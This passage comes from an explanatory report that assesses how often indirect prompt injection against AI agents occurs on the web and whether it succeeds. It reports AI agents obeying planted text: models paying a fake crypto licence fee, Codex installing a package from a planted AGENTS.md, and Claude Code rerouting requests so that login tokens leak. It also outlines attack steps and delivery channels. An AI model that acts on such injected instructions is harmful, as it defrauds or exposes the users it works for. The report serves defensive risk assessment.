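| Identify bots | 3,096 | A request that only a machine would follow, such as adding a certain word to a form |
| Replace the program's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | An order to ignore earlier instructions and do something else |
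| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | A demand for positive reviews only |
| Steal data | 13 | A request to reveal secrets or the developer's instructions |

The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, which collect pages in bulk. Much of what the study counted was part of a dispute between publishers and the companies that collect their pages. The forecasts were about a different kind of attacker than a site owner trying to keep these programs away.

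The researchers also tested whether models would follow the injections. They took 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. Models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% of runs with the page's HTML or a structured outline, and 0.2% of runs with the server's full response. Small open models did worst, following 8% of the injections in plain text. The researchers think that page structure helped because it indicated that the injected text was hidden.

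The two lowest rates are partly misleading because the models gave no usable answer in about a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the full-response runs. This happened mainly when pages were too long for some of the models.

The models in this test only had to write a summary. They had no mouse, accounts or screenshots, and the study did not examine whether an injection would affect an agent's later actions. A computer-use agent might follow injected instructions more often or less often.

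### The chance of meeting an injection

The Common Crawl results give a rough base rate of injections in ordinary pages. The Censys and Shodan results can't be included in that rate, because the researchers searched those services only for pages with injections.

9,676 pages with injections ÷ 1.2 billion pages ≈ 8 per million

Multiplying this by the rates at which models obeyed gives the number of pages on which a model would follow an injection:

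| Format | Injections obeyed | Pages per billion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, small models | 8% | about 650 |
| Plain text, all models | 3.9% | about 310 |
| HTML or outline, all models | 1.1% | about 90 |
| Full server response, all models | 0.2% | about 16 |

An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter an injection about once every three and a half years. If it obeyed 1.1% of them, it would obey one about every 300 years, and the most likely result would be some nonsense in a summary. Injections containing commands or attempts to steal data were on at most 151 pages across all three sources, or about one page in 8 million.

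These numbers give two of the factors that are multiplied to get expected harm, the chance that an agent encounters an injection and the chance that it obeys. They cover crude injections that anyone's agent might come across, and they understate the danger in several other situations.

A targeted attacker can make an encounter very likely by sending an injection to a chosen person or pushing a malicious page to the top of the search results for a particular question, so the base rate has no bearing on that victim's risk.

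Common Crawl also contains no mailboxes and almost nothing that requires a login, though browser agents do much of their work in these places. Email was one of the most effective channels in the laboratory tests. The study doesn't show whether a person's inbox is likely to contain far more injections than the public web, or none.

The keyword search could find only known phrases, almost all in English. It missed encoded text, words inside images and pages that show an injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. It would probably also have missed the plain request on Rehberger's page. Many of the attacks that worked best in tests were polite requests like this, so the search was worst at finding the most dangerous texts. An attacker who tests a text before planting it would also succeed more often than the texts in this sample did.

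One bias, by contrast, overstates how often agents encounter injections, because injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, where people and their agents spend much of their time.

### Attempts to take money

Google ran a similar search of Common Crawl and published the results the same month. It searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each match by purpose, and then checked the remaining matches by hand. Most were pranks, advertising, advice for AI summaries or attempts to keep agents away. One site sent AI visitors to a page that never finished loading.

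A few texts contained instructions to steal data or delete a visitor's files. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to succeed, and said most of the authors seemed to be experimenting or joking. It saw no significant use of the theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not say how many there were, so the increase is hard to interpret.

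Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, was more alarmed. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, from March 2026, describes prompt injection on the web as "actively weaponized". The main example is a page that sold military glasses with a fake discount and invented comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to get an automated advertisement checker to approve the page. Other pages contained instructions for agents to buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid service, make a donation or send $5,000 through PayPal.

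The two companies disagree less than their language suggests. Unit 42 rates severity by what the attacker is trying to do, so it classes an instruction to delete a database as critical even if no agent would obey it. Google gave more weight to whether an attack was likely to work. Unit 42 also wrote that it knew of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a deployed advertisement checker. Each company has a commercial reason for its emphasis, because Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells protection against these attacks and Google sells the models they target.

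Forcepoint, another security company, published its findings in the same week as Google. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists fraud, data destruction and theft of access keys among the attackers' aims. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026), one injected text gave agents able to pay step-by-step instructions for a complete PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint suspected that attackers were using organised tools because the same templates appeared on several sites.

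These payment pages are the closest real attackers have come to the attack the forecasts described. A browser agent logged in to PayPal could follow the instructions by clicking. An agent with a payment function and no screen could also follow them. None of these companies reported that any agent had paid.

SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a fake website for a Python software library that the security company Zscaler found. The site's owner had filled the page with search terms to make it rank highly, and had added hidden instructions for agents to pay a licence fee of 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, worth about $3. In this case, researchers could check whether any payments had been made.

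Zscaler tested the page with 26 models in an agent that could browse the web and make payments. Four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models and two versions of Gemini. Ether payments are public, so Zscaler could also check the attacker's wallet, which had received some money but no payment of the amount the page requested. This suggests that no agent had followed the instructions exactly, even though some models would have.

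Zscaler's other case involved a fake version of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told agents to treat the site as the real one and rank it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake site as legitimate, but only when they could not compare it with the real one. An agent that makes this mistake could send its user to a fraudulent site without making any payment itself.

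### A planted file in the Downloads folder

The most serious attempt against a particular computer used a malicious instruction file for a coding agent. In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported finding the file on a customer's machine. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that the file targeted OpenAI's Codex and was named AGENTS.md, a common name for a project's instruction file.

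Forever's researchers worked out how such an attack could proceed:

1. A website saves the file to the user's Downloads folder. Browsers can allow this without a click, and operating systems don't treat a text file as a program that needs approval.
2. The user opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task. Codex trusts the folder if the user has worked there before.
3. Codex reads the file as instructions for the project. It changes its own settings and installs a malicious software package.
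4. The new settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions also run the attacker's command, whatever the project.

The researchers' explanation of the first step is unconfirmed, because nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine. Forever's software stopped the attack before the agent could install the package.

In the company's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. It helped that the file was long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, since Codex refused a short request to install the package. Claude's behaviour in October 2024 had similarly depended on presentation.

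The researchers also wrote their own file for Anthropic's Claude Code. It presented a settings change as part of a company's internal network, but the change sent the agent's requests to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change about 50% of the time. The requests contained the user's login token, which the researchers could use to take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they could also run code during the same session.

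The two rates don't show which agent is safer, because the attacks differed and Help Net Security gives no number of trials. Forever sells software that monitors agents, so it gains from concern about such attacks. It did tell readers they could protect themselves without buying anything, mainly by keeping coding agents out of the Downloads folder.

This case also shows how web browsing can expose a coding agent to attack. About a quarter of the agent sessions in Forever's data opened a browser, so an agent could visit the page that delivers the file and later follow the instruction in it. The instruction would still reach the model through the file rather than the screen.

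### Malicious add-ons

Criminals can also publish a tool and wait for someone to install it. Many agents load "skills", small packages of instructions and code for specific tasks. The security company ESET examined 900,000 skills in public collections. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reports that the number ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 in the first half of 2026.

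About one skill in 300 was malicious, compared with one page in 124,000 containing an injection in the Common Crawl search. The comparison is loose, because people choose which skills to install and some malicious skills are ordinary malware. Still, someone who installs skills carelessly seems much more likely to meet an attack than someone whose agent opens random web pages.

The FakeGit campaign used about 7,600 fraudulent GitHub projects to spread malware. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026), more than 800 of them posed as skills or as Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect agents to outside tools. These projects show that criminals are interested in people who use coding agents, but they can't all count as prompt injection attacks, because malware that a person downloads and runs needs no prompt injection.

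A Russia-aligned group known as UAC-0099 used prompt injection to try to hide its malware from defenders, rather than to take over an agent. The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a malicious script containing a prompt about nuclear weapons, meant to interfere with AI tools that examine code. The group presumably chose that subject so that a model would refuse to continue.

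### Tools for sale

The security company Proofpoint found sellers on closed forums who were refining tools to attack AI agents and offering them by subscription. Tarre (2026) covered the research on 30 July in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, and Underhill (2026) drew on it in August in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*.

An advertisement shows that a seller hopes to find buyers, but not that anyone has bought the tool or that it works. Sellers on these forums also make claims that nobody can check. One said that a hacking tool running on stolen AI accounts had found 1,072 weaknesses, but the only evidence was the seller's own dashboard.

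Bitsight, a company that monitors such forums, followed 16 of them from February to August 2026. Combined mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and MCP rose by 67%, but mentions of prompt injection alone could have grown by much less or much more. Jailbreaking remained the most discussed AI subject. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49%, partly because police had shut down some groups and others had probably moved to private channels.

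One forum member used a browser-automation agent to break into a company's account on Notion, a shared notes service. The criminal directed the agent from the start, so the case is not evidence that attackers can take over other people's agents.

### Demonstrations in July 2026

Researchers have kept finding new attacks faster than criminals have adopted them. Constantin (*AI agent security*, 2026) counted four research teams that broke into AI agents within about ten days in July 2026, including one that corrupted an agent's memory.

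Another of the teams, from Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks on them, but it did not check whether a click came from a person. Any other extension in the same browser could forge a click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, Claude read them silently.

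The victim would first have to install the attacker's extension. The flaw was a missing check in ordinary software, and the attack did not depend on Claude obeying text written by a stranger. Constantin groups it with the other attacks because they all exploit the access people give to agents. The flaw is a reason to worry about browser agents in general, but it provides little evidence about prompt injection from web pages.

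### Real attacks by target

The table sorts the main cases by the kind of agent they target and by the strength of the evidence. Some texts could affect more than one kind of agent, so each appears under the kind it suits best.

| Target | Researchers' demonstrations | Attempts by real attackers | Confirmed victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-use agents, including browser agents | Rehberger's attack on Claude; Brave's on Comet; Zenity's on several browsers; Manifold's on Claude for Chrome | Pages that order an agent to pay, found by Unit 42 and Forcepoint, though agents without a screen could also obey them | None in these reports |
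| Coding agents | Rehberger's attack on OpenHands; Forever's file for Claude Code | The file for Codex; the fake Python library; some malicious skills | None in these reports |
| Email assistants | Salt Labs' attack on Manus | None in these reports | None in these reports |
| Crawlers and other automatic readers | Summarising tests in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* | Most of the 15,387 injections; the military-glasses advertisement; the fake DeBank site; UAC-0099's script | None in these reports |

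None of these reports documents a loss from an attack on an agent using screen-based control. The evidence for such attacks comes from researchers and from a few web pages with payment instructions that no agent is known to have followed.

Crawlers are the target of far more attempts than any other system, but few of those injections could do serious harm. Attempts to steal something or take over a machine appear to target coding agents more than computer-use agents. The file for Codex named a particular product, contained a working attack and reached a real user's computer. None of the reports describes a comparable attempt against a browser agent.

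It is uncertain whether attacks on coding agents are really ahead of attacks on other agents, because the companies studied different things. Forever monitors coding agents, and ESET examined collections of skills. Google and Unit 42 searched web pages but did not see what agents did after visiting them. A company that monitored logged-in browsers or private mailboxes the way Forever monitors coding agents might find attacks there too.

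### What attackers stand to gain

Google says serious attacks have been rare because prompt injection used to be difficult and agents that followed injected instructions often failed to complete the harmful action. It expects attacks to increase in number and quality because agents have become more capable and criminals can use AI to automate their own work.

The fake Python library shows how poor the returns can be. In Zscaler's test, 15% of the models paid. If the same share of agents visiting the page paid $3 each, which is a generous assumption, the attacker would need about 2,200 visits to earn $1,000. Those visits would have to come from agents that have a cryptocurrency wallet and permission to spend from it, and few agents have both. Zscaler suspected that the attacker kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, but the low price also limits what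 the attacker earns from each success.

A developer's computer is worth more to an attacker because it may contain source code, passwords and login tokens. The attack on Codex would also have kept working in later sessions. Criminals already know how to spread fake software packages, so adding an instruction file takes little extra work. Coding agents appeal to attackers because of what the agents can reach and how easily an attacker can deliver the text. They are not clearly easier to mislead, and in Gray Swan's competition they were slightly harder to attack than computer-use agents.

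Adoption figures suggest that browser agents could become more attractive targets for attackers. More than a third of consumers in the 2026 survey had given an agent access to their email, but the survey covered every kind of agent, so it doesn't show how many people let one use a logged-in browser. Forever found that about half its customers had run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but these customers had bought software to protect such agents, so they are not typical computer users.

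Based on the survey, we would expect more attacks than anyone has reported if access to accounts were enough to attract criminals. Attackers may not have noticed the opportunity yet, they may still earn more from phishing, or their attacks may be succeeding undetected.

### Why successful attacks may go unnoticed

A hijacked agent acts through the user's accounts and usually from the user's computer. Its requests look like the user's to a bank or an email provider, because the browser sends the same cookies with both. A victim who finds an order they don't recognize may blame a careless click, a stolen password or an ordinary mistake by the agent.

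Agents work at a different speed from people. Help Net Security advises companies to record how often their employees normally log in to services such as Slack and GitHub, so that they can spot an automated browser. These records could reveal a criminal's agent in an employee's account. They are much less useful when an attacker has hijacked the employee's own agent, which works at the same pace whether it is following the user or the attacker.

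To establish that prompt injection caused a loss, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read as well as what it did. The injected text may be gone by the time anyone investigates. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* reports that when pages were reloaded in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared within three months. An attacker can also remove the text once it has worked.

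AI companies can examine such records for their own products. But OpenAI's statement that few attackers had adopted the technique is now almost a year old and predates most of the attempts described above.

The lack of confirmed victims is therefore better evidence about some kinds of harm than others. If criminals were regularly emptying bank accounts through browser agents, many victims would notice the missing money and some would trace it to the agent. Small payments and copied emails are much easier to miss. If an attacker read a mailbox once through an agent, and the agent then gave its user a normal summary, the user might see nothing to report.
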